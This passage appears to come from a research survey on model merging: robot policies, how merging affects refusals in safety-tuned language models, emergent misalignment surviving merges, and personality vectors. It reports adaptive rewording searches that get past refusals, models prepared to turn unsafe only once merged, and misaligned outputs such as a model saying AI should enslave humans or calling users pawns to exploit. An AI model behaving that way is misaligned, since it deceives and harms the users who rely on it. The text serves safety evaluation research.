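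Freezing the interface during fine-tuning prevents this mismatch. On 18 simulated kitchen tasks, it raised the average success rate of four merging methods from 17.0% to 52.8%, while the separate experts averaged 65.6%. The group's full method, PolicyWeave, reached 64.7% by choosing which experts to merge after seeing the instruction and the first images.

PolicyWeave often uses one expert unchanged instead of merging several. On ten long LIBERO tasks, it selected an average of 1.076 experts, so at least 92% of runs involved no merging. Its 75.4% success rate there is mainly evidence that it can pick the right expert. On four tasks with a real Piper arm, it averaged 67.5% success, compared with 48.8% for the better of two models trained on all the tasks together.

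### Merging what reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning improved the kitchen experts from 65.6% to 76.2%, but the best fixed merge rose only from 58.9% to 62.8%. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which studied other agents, suggests a possible reason. Because reinforcement learning changes few weights, averaging dilutes any change that only one agent made. The paper's method averages the changes that several agents share and keeps the others at full strength.

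Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMerge*, leave the original policy alone and merge only small corrections to it. Each correction is a separate network R, trained by reinforcement learning, and the robot's action is

a = π_base(o) + α·R(o),

with α = 0.05 in simulation. Before merging two corrections, the method compares them on the same observations. It multiplies their average agreement in direction, from −1 to 1, by their average agreement in size, from 0 to 1. For corrections of (2, 0) and (1, 0), the direction score is 1 and the size score is 2·1/(2 + 1) = 0.67. The product is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the method merges them. Corrections of (2, 0) and (−1, 0) score −0.67 and stay separate.

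On a real Franka arm with a robotic hand, this reduced four corrections to two, one for each type of grasp. Success on the tasks learned so far averaged 75% during training, compared with 54% for an earlier method. Further reinforcement learning after each merge contributed to this result. The real robot also clipped every action. Merging cannot remove this limit, because it is applied after the network, but clipping individual actions does not control where a long series of them leads.

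### Small errors over many actions

A merged policy can predict single actions almost as well as the policies it was made from and still fail at the task. If each action is right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the task fail, a task of 100 actions succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 97% per action, it succeeds only about 5% of the time.

Real policies can recover from some mistakes, but a mistake can also make the next one more likely. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained by imitation has mostly seen situations that a skilled demonstrator reached. A small error can therefore take it somewhere unfamiliar. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models this by adding a fixed amount k to the error rate after each mistake. If the rate starts at ε, it reaches 1 after (1 − ε)/k mistakes, and the robot then errs at every step. With ε = 0.01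 and k = 0.09, this takes 11 mistakes. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that missed a bowl but still carried its empty gripper to the plate.

Tests on recorded data miss this effect because the policy's errors never change its later inputs. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), a compressed robot policy kept 99.6% of the original's accuracy at predicting gripper movements. When it controlled a simulated robot, it grasped the object in 11 of 24 trials, compared with 20 for the original.

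Merged policies show the same pattern. In one kitchen task, the robot's base drifted 54 cm in 160 steps with a plain average of Zhang and colleagues' experts, but stayed within 0.1 cm with the frozen-interface version. On the long LIBERO tasks, fixed merges with a frozen interface achieved an average of 54% to 61% of the goals but finished only 14% to 28% of the tasks.

In *GeoMerge-OPD*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) saw a more striking failure in a simulated humanoid robot. They merged experts for closing a door, opening an oven, and bending down to pick something up. The merged policy kept sending walking commands during the bending task, which requires the robot to stand still, although the bending expert never did. Fine-tuning had pushed the network's internal signals in largely opposite directions in the bending and door experts, with a typical cosine of −0.73.

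The group first added a penalty during fine-tuning that stops a few directions from dominating each expert's weight changes. After merging, they trained the policy in the simulator, using each task's expert to correct it in the situations it reached. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials.

| Policy | Bend and pick | Close door | Open oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experts, ordinary fine-tuning | 9 | 10 | 10 |
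| One model trained on all three tasks | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Best merge, with penalty | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Same merge, then trained on all three tasks | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Same merge, then corrected by the experts | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Expert corrections applied to a merge made without the penalty produced only 7 successes in 30 trials. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, a policy made with the full method succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 18 for separate experts. The robot stood still for both tasks, so these trials did not test the conflict with walking.

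The unwanted walking is the closest these experiments come to a safety result, since none of them tests whether limits on speed and force, or bans on certain actions, still hold after the transfer.

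## Merging expert models into a safety-tuned model

Developers often merge a specialist model into a general one that already declines harmful requests, hoping to gain the skill and keep the refusals. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) published what they believed to be the first safety measurements of such merges. Their merged models gave more harmful replies than the safety-tuned parent, and sometimes more than any parent. Later studies found that the outcome depends heavily on which models are merged. They also found that models with similar scores on a fixed list of harmful requests can differ widely when a tester searches for wordings that get past their refusals.

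### Two hosts and two experts

Hammoud and colleagues paired each of two safety-tuned hosts with a specialised donor of the same architecture: Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH-2, for science and mathematics skills, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM, for biomedical knowledge. They then gave every model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to label each reply safe or unsafe. The safety score is the percentage of replies labelled safe, so a score of 72.7 means a harmful response rate of 27.3%.

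The table shows merges made with TIES. For the plain merge, the group tried a grid of settings and kept the combination with the highest accuracy in the donor's subject. For the last two columns, an evolutionary search chose the settings, using either examples from the donor's subject alone or those examples plus a set of refusals.

| | Host | Donor | Plain merge | Tuned on expert data | Tuned on expert and safety data |
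|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and science donor: safety | 91.5 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Mistral and science donor: accuracy | 49.6 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| Llama and biology donor: safety | 97.9 | 48.3 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Llama and biology donor: accuracy | 68.9 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 73.6 |

### Whether one bad model spoils the bunch

Both plain merges have safety scores between those of their parents, which does not support the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". The Mistral merge sits 30% of the way up from the donor's score to the host's, and the Llama merge 83% of the way. The biology donor was less safe than the other donor, but its merge was much safer. Merging with SLERP instead of TIES gave scores of 75.1 and 82.3, also between the parents' scores. The group picked settings for accuracy alone, so the same grid may have contained safer merges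 that were almost as accurate.

Other results fit the subtitle better. Tuning on expert data lowered the Mistral merge's safety score to 61.6, below both parents. The group also merged Mistral and MAmmoTH-2 with a third model, WizardMath (safety score 80.0). Tuning this merge on expert data gave 49.1 with TIES and 48.3 with DARE-TIES, while the least safe parent scored 65.0. But a TIES merge of the same three models without this tuning scored 76.5, so the least safe parent alone can't explain the drop.

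Hammoud and colleagues found a similar case in public use, a DARE merge of seven Mistral models that users had downloaded more than 3,000 times by June 2024. The parents' safety scores ranged from 61.8 to 93.0 and averaged 77.5, with three of them at about 62. The merged model scored 53.0. A merge can therefore be less safe than all of its parents, and checking the parents separately does not rule this out.

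### Choosing mixing weights with safety in mind

The search that produced the safer merges needed examples of good behaviour to aim for. To make them, Hammoud and colleagues had a model without safety restrictions write harmful questions, then collected answers from all the models in the merge. Llama Guard 2 picked out the refusals, and the group kept one at random for each question. The experts wrote questions and answers about their own subjects. The search then looked for the settings that minimised

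(loss on the refusals) + 0.3 × (loss on the expert answers),

where the loss measures how poorly the merged model predicts the stored reply.

Adding the refusals raised safety by about 16 points in both pairs and slightly improved accuracy. Weighting the two losses equally lowered the Llama merge's safety from 96.0 to 88.9 without making it more accurate. With only 200 examples of each kind, the method gave a safety score of 95.6, nearly the same as with 1,000.

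Part of that 16-point gain reflects the poor quality of the generated expert data. When the group replaced it with 1,000 real biology questions, tuning on expert data alone gave a safety score of 89.7, and adding real harmful prompts with refusals raised this to 96.2. Llama Guard 2 both helped choose the refusals and scored the result, so the merged models may have an advantage on this test. That advantage is probably small, because the search adjusts only a few settings. A more basic limit is that the method needs at least one parent model that refuses reliably.

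Every recipe the search tries means building and testing another model. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, reduced the number of trials by predicting most of the results. They restrict the mixing weights λ to positive numbers or zeros that add up to 1, then test each expert alone and each pair in equal parts. If expert k scores Mₖ and the equal mixture of i and j scores Mᵢⱼ, the predicted score of any other mixture is

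Σ λₖ(2λₖ − 1)·Mₖ + Σ 4λᵢλⱼ·Mᵢⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. Suppose two experts score 40 and 60, and their equal mixture scores 56. A mixture with one quarter of the first and three quarters of the second has a predicted score of −5 + 22.5 + 42 = 59.5.

Jeong and colleagues used eight experts, including one trained for safety. Eight experts require 36 tests, which took about four to five hours on one GPU. Predictions from these tests ranked 150 untested mixtures well, with rank correlations of 0.94 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B. In three of four comparisons, the chosen merge matched or beat an evolutionary search that used 150 to 200 tests.

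SLIM predicts the average of five scores, for instruction following, mathematics, programming, translation and safety. If a merge loses 20 points on safety but gains 5 on each of the others, the average stays the same. A developer who needs a minimum level of safety would therefore have to impose it separately. Predictions for single subjects can also be poor. For Gemma's mathematics scores, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was −0.24.

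### The host and donor matter more than the method

In *When Skills Meet Safety* (August 2026), Ma, Shi and colleagues introduced SkillSafe-Bench, a more systematic comparison. They merged one donor at a time into three instruction-tuned hosts from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. One donor was a model trained in mathematics, and the other was an uncensored version of the host, altered to refuse less. They used four merging methods, each at five strengths, which produced 120 merged models.

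Each model answered 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. A reply counted as harmful only if two separate classifiers both labelled it harmful. On 100 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, this rule matched their labels 84% of the time. The table gives the percentage of replies that were harmful for task arithmetic at three of the strengths λ.

| Host | Donor | Host alone | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
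|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 19.5 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 46.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 48.3 | 51.5 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 65.2 |

The merging method had little effect on these figures. For a given host, donor and strength, results from the four methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points, while changing the donor shifted the results for the Qwen merges by as much as 50 points.

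This agreement is less surprising because each merge had only one donor. TIES and DARE mainly reduce interference between donors, and plain averaging and task arithmetic amount to the same calculation when there is only one.

The apparent safety gain from the mathematics donor in Qwen and Llama was mostly an artefact of the scoring. Ma and colleagues looked at the replies and traced most of the improvement to requests for copyrighted text. The two classifiers often marked a reply as harmful when the model had tried to reproduce a text, whether or not it had succeeded. HarmBench's official check, which compares the reply with the real text, flagged none of the copyright replies that the group rechecked from Qwen and its mathematics merges.

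Mistral's harmful response rate, by contrast, rose with either donor, and at λ = 0.6 it was slightly higher with the mathematics donor than with the uncensored one. Ma and colleagues conclude that a host with weak safety tuning can lose it in any merge, while a host with strong tuning can absorb a harmless donor. Only one of their three hosts was weak, so their conclusion is plausible but the evidence is thin. The effects of harmless donors also vary. Merging Qwen with a model trained on ordinary instructions raised its harmful response rate from 20% to 28%, while a programming donor raised it only to 24%.

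An expert's ancestry may help explain why Hammoud and colleagues saw larger losses from useful donors. As the first section showed, averaging a safety-tuned host θ + s with an expert θ + t, trained from the same base θ, halves the safety change s. More generally, adding the expert's difference from the host, t − s, at strength λ gives

θ + (1 − λ)s + λt,

so the merge removes part of the safety tuning as it adds the skill. Ma and colleagues trained their mathematics donor from the safety-tuned host, which gives it weights θ + s + t. The difference is then just t, and the merge leaves s in place. New weight changes can still interfere with refusals, as the Mistral results show, but at least the merge doesn't subtract the safety tuning directly.

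Safety scores also depend on the test. Hammoud and colleagues' Mistral host gave safe replies to 91.5% of their prompts, while Ma and colleagues' host, a slightly later version of the same model, gave harmful replies to 48.3% of theirs. The two groups used different prompts and classifiers, so their safety scores can't be compared.

### When safety is one of several experts

The merging method matters when safety tuning is itself one of several experts being merged. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, merged five LoRA experts for mathematics, programming, instruction following, other languages and safety. They used three small Qwen 3.5 models and varied how long each expert had trained. In the largest, with 4 billion parameters, the merged models refused at most 25.5% of HarmBench requests with plain averaging, 50% with task arithmetic and 68.5% with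 TIES.

Much of this gap probably arises because averaging weakens the safety change more than TIES does. Averaging five experts applies each one's changes at a fifth of full strength, while TIES averages only the experts that made a sizeable change in the chosen direction. Longer training widened the gap. When each expert had trained for five times its individual best length, the averaged 4B model refused 6% of requests, while the TIES merge still refused 64%.

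A greedy soup did about as badly as plain averaging, with refusal rates between 7% and 23%. Kozodoi and colleagues chose which models to include by accuracy, so the soup could leave out the safety expert. Hammoud and colleagues' search on expert data also didn't account for safety.

A high refusal rate can hide the loss of other safety skills. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, and another to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm. The table shows the results in percent.

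| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Grades harm correctly | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7 | 0.3 | 92.9 |
| Refusal expert | 88.0 | 0.8 | 73.8 |
| Grading expert | 0.8 | 77.0 | 100.0 |
| Plain average | 81.1 | 12.7 | 81.0 |
| TIES merge | 82.2 | 0.6 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 85.3 | 0.8 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept nearly all of the refusals of harmful requests but lost almost all of the grading ability. They also refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original model. Measuring only refusals of harmful requests would have made every merge look successful.

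The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so they didn't oppose each other overall. But the refusal vector was four to five times as large in every layer, and it came from about 29 times as much training data. TIES favours large changes, and where the two vectors had opposite signs for a weight, it kept the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time.

Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal expert on the same number of examples as the grading expert. Plain averaging and TIES still lost the grading skill. DARE-TIES recovered a little of that skill, reaching 20.0%, but the refusal rate fell to 29.2%. The difference in the number of training examples therefore explains only part of the loss. These were very small models merged in equal shares, and other proportions might have kept more of both skills.

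### Fixed prompts and adaptive tests

All the scores so far come from static tests, which give every model the same prompts. In an adaptive test, the tester searches for wordings that make a particular model comply. Earlier research had found that safety tuning acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Ma and colleagues therefore suspected that merging might damage a model's deeper defences but leave enough of this effect on the opening tokens to pass a static test.

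The table compares harmful response rates, in percent, on 50 of the HarmBench requests before and after an automated search on those same requests, with the mathematics donor merged at λ = 0.6.

| Model | Static test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen host | 24 | 48 |
| Qwen mathematics merge | 10 | 28 |
| Llama host | 20 | 22 |
| Llama mathematics merge | 6 | 12 |
| Mistral host | 50 | 50 |
| Mistral mathematics merge | 64 | 54 |

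The Qwen and Llama hosts looked about equally safe on the static test, but the search doubled Qwen's harmful response rate and barely changed Llama's. A search five times as long left the Llama mathematics merge's rate at 12% but raised the Qwen merge's to 40%. The copyright requests had made the difference look smaller. Across the Qwen mathematics merges, the average gap between the two tests was 17 points with those requests and 25 without.

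Ma and colleagues decided beforehand to claim a general gap between static and adaptive scores only if it averaged more than 15 points. The gap was large for Qwen but close to zero for Llama and Mistral, so they claimed only that a static score does not predict an adaptive one.

A second test used a fixed set of rewordings for each request and kept the reply that seemed least like a refusal. The rewordings don't change in response to the model, so the test isn't fully adaptive, but it was often the harder one. The group used it to extend the comparison to three more hosts. The static figures below come from all 400 requests, and the other figures come from the 50.

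| Host | Host, static | Host, reworded | Mathematics merge, static | Mathematics merge, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 76 | 10.0 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 54 | 14 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 64 | 2 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Gemma had the best static score of the six hosts, yet it complied with most of the reworded requests. The table shows that the 7B Qwen and Gemma hosts were already at least as vulnerable before merging, which gives little support to the original suspicion that merging removes the deeper defences. The larger Qwen model may be an exception, because its compliance rate rose by 16 percentage points after merging, or eight requests out of 50.

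Passing one of these tests doesn't mean passing the other. The automated search got the Gemma merge to comply with only 4% of requests, while simple rewordings reached 60%. For Phi-4-mini, the search reached 32% and the rewordings 14%. A low score on the automated search may just mean that the search was poor, so these figures are best read as minimum levels of vulnerability. Song and Zheng also recommend testing merged models adversarially alongside ordinary safety benchmarks.

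Ma and colleagues studied merges made without malicious intent. They also cite work showing that someone can deliberately prepare models that are safe when tested individually but unsafe once merged.

### Adding reasoning to a safety-tuned model

Reasoning models are tempting donors, because reasoning training is expensive and the donors are often less safe than the hosts. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, developed a way to merge a reasoning model with a specialist in another field, such as medicine, finance or safety. It selects weights by their sensitivity,

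Iⱼ = average of |∂L/∂θⱼ|,

which measures how much the loss L would change if weight θⱼ moved slightly. The method has four steps:

1. Run each model on 100 examples from its own field and compute the sensitivity of every weight.
2. Select the most sensitive 5% of weights in the specialist and the least sensitive 5% in the reasoning model.
3. Discard any weight that appears in both selections.
4. Add the remaining changes from both models to their common base at full strength.

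Yang and colleagues justify the counterintuitive choice of the least sensitive weights with an experiment in which they added parts of a reasoning model's task vector to its base model. The resulting model scored 83% on school mathematics problems when they added the changes to the least sensitive 10% of weights, but collapsed when they added the changes to the most sensitive weights. They conclude that reasoning ability resides in the insensitive weights, but the result could also mean only that changing those weights is less likely to break the model.

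The safety merge combined a safety-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the harmful response rate on HarmBench.

| Model | School mathematics | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety parent | 69.4 | 74.0 | 13.3 | 8 |
| Reasoning parent | 87.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 | 46 |
| Task arithmetic | 62.2 | 42.8 | 6.7 | 40 |
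| DARE | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| ReasonAny | 86.3 | 69.4 | 33.3 | 8 |

The model merged with DARE got a perfect safety score only because its output was incoherent, so the classifier found nothing harmful in it. Its perplexity was above 500,000, compared with 9 for the safety-tuned parent. The model merged with TIES was similarly broken, with 2% harmful responses and a score below 1% on school mathematics. Safety scores for merged models therefore need to be read alongside a test of ordinary ability.

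ReasonAny's merged model matched the safety parent's harmful response rate and kept nearly all of the reasoning parent's skill at school mathematics. It lost much more skill on harder problems. It solved 10 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 18 for the reasoning parent, and did worse than the safety parent on MATH-500.

The pattern was similar in larger models. Merging lowered the AIME score from 63.3% to 46.7% at 14 billion parameters and from 73.3% to 56.7% at 32 billion, while harmful responses stayed at 3% and 4%, respectively. Simpler methods also worked better at these sizes. At 14 billion parameters, task arithmetic gave 9% harmful responses and solved 36.7% of the AIME problems, so the more elaborate method had a smaller advantage.

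When ReasonAny merged a medical model with a reasoning model, the result scored 48.0% on a set of medical exam questions, between the medical model's 54.5% and the reasoning model's 30.2%. When it merged a finance model with a reasoning model, the result scored 55.9% on questions about financial reports, higher than either original model.

Some of the reported numbers can't all be right. In the 7B experiments, each of the seven merging methods has exactly the same MATH-500 score whether the second donor is the safety model or the medical one. The paper also gives two different values for the safety merge on each of two further safety tests. The second value on each test matches the result for a Llama merge, which suggests a copying error. The paper consistently reports the 8% harmful response rate, but the comparisons between methods need an independent rerun.

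## Merging models that carry unintended harmful behaviour

The tests in the previous section measured how often a merged model complied with harmful requests. A model can pass them and still give harmful advice to users who asked for nothing harmful. This happens in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, found that a merged model keeps most of this behaviour if both parent models have it. If only one parent has it, the broad misbehaviour fades faster than the narrow harmful behaviour it came from.

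### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

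Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than their content. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a low harmful response rate does not rule out emergent misalignment.

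It is less clear why the misbehaviour spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model can learn to misbehave on only one subject, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution.

### Measuring what a merge keeps

Zhou and Rodolà merged LoRA adapters released with *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a project that built small misaligned models for research. For each of two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, they used one adapter trained on bad medical advice and one trained on risky financial advice. An adapter's trained behaviour is giving bad answers on its own subject, and its emergent behaviour is giving them to general questions.

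Each behaviour had eight questions tailored to it. For example, one general question is how to make a quick buck, and in the financial version a financial adviser asks it. Another language model graded the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

The merged weight changes are

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)·ΔW_adapter + λ·ΔW_other,

where λ is the partner's share. At λ = 0.4, the misaligned adapter acts at 60% of its original strength. Zhou and Rodolà first rescaled the partner so that its changes were as large as the misaligned adapter's in every part of the network. This is called norm-matching, and it makes a given λ mean the same thing for different partners.

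They then calculated how much of each behaviour was left:

retention = (score after merging − floor) / (score before merging − floor).

The floor is the base model's score without any adapter. If the score on a yes-or-no task with a floor of 50% falls from 90% to 70%, 20 of the original 40 points above the floor remain, so retention is 50%. For misalignment, the floor was zero.

### When both parents are misaligned

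The table shows how much broad misalignment remained after merging. When both adapters were misaligned, it compares the merged model's rate with the weighted average of the two parents' rates.

| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
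| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

Simple algebra suggests why the partner matters so much. Suppose the medical adapter's changes are a + c and the financial adapter's are b + c, where c is a shared part that causes broad misalignment. Mixing them gives

(1 − λ)(a + c) + λ(b + c) = (1 − λ)a + λb + c,

so c stays at full strength whatever the value of λ. With a benign partner that lacks c, only (1 − λ)c is left.

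There is good evidence that misaligned adapters share a component, at least in how they change a model's activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied three misaligned adapters for the same Qwen model, trained on medical, financial and extreme sports advice. They shifted the model's activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

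Nadaf also looked for the source of this direction in the original model. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations therefore came from the description. The main differences form a small set of directions, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace, and these directions overlapped strongly across four subjects.

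Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero. Adding them to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning, raised it to as much as 45.4%. Random directions had almost no effect in either test. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved a related direction into a model that shared only pretraining with its source, and about 2.8% of the receiving model's answers became misaligned.

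Nadaf subtracted such directions from the weight changes of the three published adapters, as a developer might do to a donor before merging. The part that matched the persona subspace made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and removing it did not selectively reduce broad misalignment in any of the adapters. Blocking the directions during training did reduce it, but also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. All of Nadaf's measurements come from a single model with 14 billion parameters.

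### When the partner is benign

Merging with a benign partner weakened both kinds of harmful behaviour, but at different rates. For the Qwen medical adapter at λ = 0.4, 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the bad medical advice remained.

These percentages are shares of the original rates. Suppose the original adapter gave misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. After the merge, the rates would be 3% and about 22%. A tester who collected 50 answers to general questions would expect one or two bad ones, but would have about a 22% chance of seeing none (0.97⁵⁰). Fifty answers to medical questions would include about eleven bad ones. The merged model could therefore pass a test for broad misalignment and still give dangerous advice on about one medical question in five.

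Zhou and Rodolà measured how much of their trained, narrow behaviour and their emergent, broad misalignment four adapters kept at seven mixing weights. The adapters kept significantly more of the narrow behaviour in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and never kept significantly more of the broad misalignment. Most of the six unclear cases were at the extremes, where either little had changed or both behaviours had nearly disappeared. The size of the gap varied. When Zhou and Rodolà mixed in random weight changes at λ = 0.25, the Qwen medical adapter kept 67% of its narrow behaviour and 38% of its broad misalignment, while the Qwen financial adapter kept 88% and 87%.

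The merging method affected how much of each behaviour remained. At λ = 0.2 on Qwen, plain mixing kept 55% of the broad misalignment and 70% of the bad medical advice, while TIES kept 26% and 50%. DARE kept about as much as plain mixing. TIES looks safer here because it weakens the adapter more, but it would presumably also weaken a wanted skill in the same adapter.

Zhou and Rodolà attribute the gap to redundancy, meaning that more of the weight changes can independently produce the narrow behaviour the model was trained on. When they kept only random portions of each adapter's changes, without merging, the narrow behaviour survived better than the broad misalignment in all 30 cases. When they kept only the largest quarter of the changes, Qwen retained 86% of its narrow behaviour and 74% of its broad misalignment, so the smaller changes were not the main source of either. Another possible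 explanation is that training pushed the narrow behaviour further past the point where it shows up in answers, so it can weaken more before it appears less often.

The main tests used norm-matching, but developers normally merge adapters at their original sizes. A mathematics adapter merged this way produced the same gap, but a retrieval adapter removed both behaviours at a share of only 10%. Some ordinary adapters may therefore remove misaligned behaviour at a much smaller share than the main tests suggest.

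The study is also limited because it tested few models and used only LoRA adapters. Merging fully fine-tuned models also changes parts of the network that these adapters don't change. Each misalignment rate in the main tests came from about 1,400 answers to only eight questions, so results on other questions could differ by more than the statistical tests imply. Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial questions themselves and consider the medical results stronger evidence. The automatic grader agreed with a human on 90% of 62 answers.

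Adapters from public collections can also have more basic problems. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, in *Audit Before You Merge*, found some adapters made for a different version of the base model and others that changed almost nothing. They recommend checking for both before merging.

### Abilities that appear only with joint training

Merging can also fail to produce what training on the combined data would have. Zhou and Rodolà tested this with activation oracles, LoRA adapters that let a language model answer questions about another model's activations. One oracle had learned to classify activations, another had learned to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a joint oracle had trained on both tasks.

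The emergent ability was finding a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task that none of the oracles was trained on. The joint oracle found the word in 23.7% of cases, while neither of the two separate oracles exceeded 9.5%. Zhou and Rodolà call such an ability superadditive. All merges of the separate oracles found the word in between 6.2% and 12.6% of cases. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification skill but only 53% of its success at finding secret words.

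The geometric explanation is that a weighted merge can only scale its parents' weight changes and add them together. Suppose a model has three weights, the parents' changes are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and joint training gives a change of (2, 1, 3). Every weighted merge has the form (α, β, 0), so the closest one is (2, 1, 0), which leaves the third weight unchanged. It captures 2² + 1² = 5 of the joint change's squared length of 14, or 36%.

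For the real oracles, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the α and β that minimise

‖ΔW_joint − α·ΔW_classify − β·ΔW_question‖².

The best merge captured 37% of the squared length for Qwen3-8B and 30% for Gemma-2-9B. Choosing separate values for each part of the network raised these figures only to 40% and 33%. The parents' changes were almost perpendicular, so conflict between them was not the main problem.

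The missing part by itself found none of the secret words. But gradually adding it to the closest merge raised the success rate almost linearly, from 9.7% to 23.7%.

This shows that no weighted merge can copy the joint oracle's weights. A merge might still have the ability, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour, as the reordered networks in the first section did. TIES is also not limited to weighted sums, although it did no better in the tests.

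Nadaf compared the effects of merging and joint training on misalignment. For joint training, Nadaf trained one adapter on bad examples from four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code). For merging, Nadaf trained four adapters, each on one subject's share of the same data, and added their weight changes together. The table shows how much each approach raised the log-probability of prepared answers compared with the original model, in nats (natural-log units).

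| Approach | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four adapters merged | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| One adapter trained on all four subjects | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.3 |

Joint training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than merging did. But it raised the log-probability of aligned answers by even more, so the merged adapter was more misaligned when measured by the difference between the two. This is at most weak evidence that broad misalignment is superadditive. Merging can still create new harm, since Hammoud and colleagues found merged models that were less safe than any of their parent models.

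### Moving personality traits

Task vectors can carry personality traits as well as skills. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on ten sets of 10,000 dialogues, one for a high and one for a low level of each of five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They call the ten task vectors personality vectors. To measure the effect, they interviewed each merged model with a standard personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored its answers from 1 to 5.

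Scaling a vector controlled the strength of the trait, with correlations above 0.9, and agreeableness could range from 1.1 to 4.9. At twice the normal strength, the low-agreeableness vector made the model describe the user as a pawn to exploit and discard. When five vectors were used at once, the average correlation fell to about 0.58, or 0.65 with DARE. The vectors resembled one another, probably because they all came from training on similar dialogues.

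Subtracting a vector did not reliably produce the opposite trait:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Subtracting low-trait vectors lowered all five scores, although Sun and colleagues write that it raises them. Some answers were disclaimers that an AI has no feelings, so subtraction may have removed part of the model's conversational style along with the trait.

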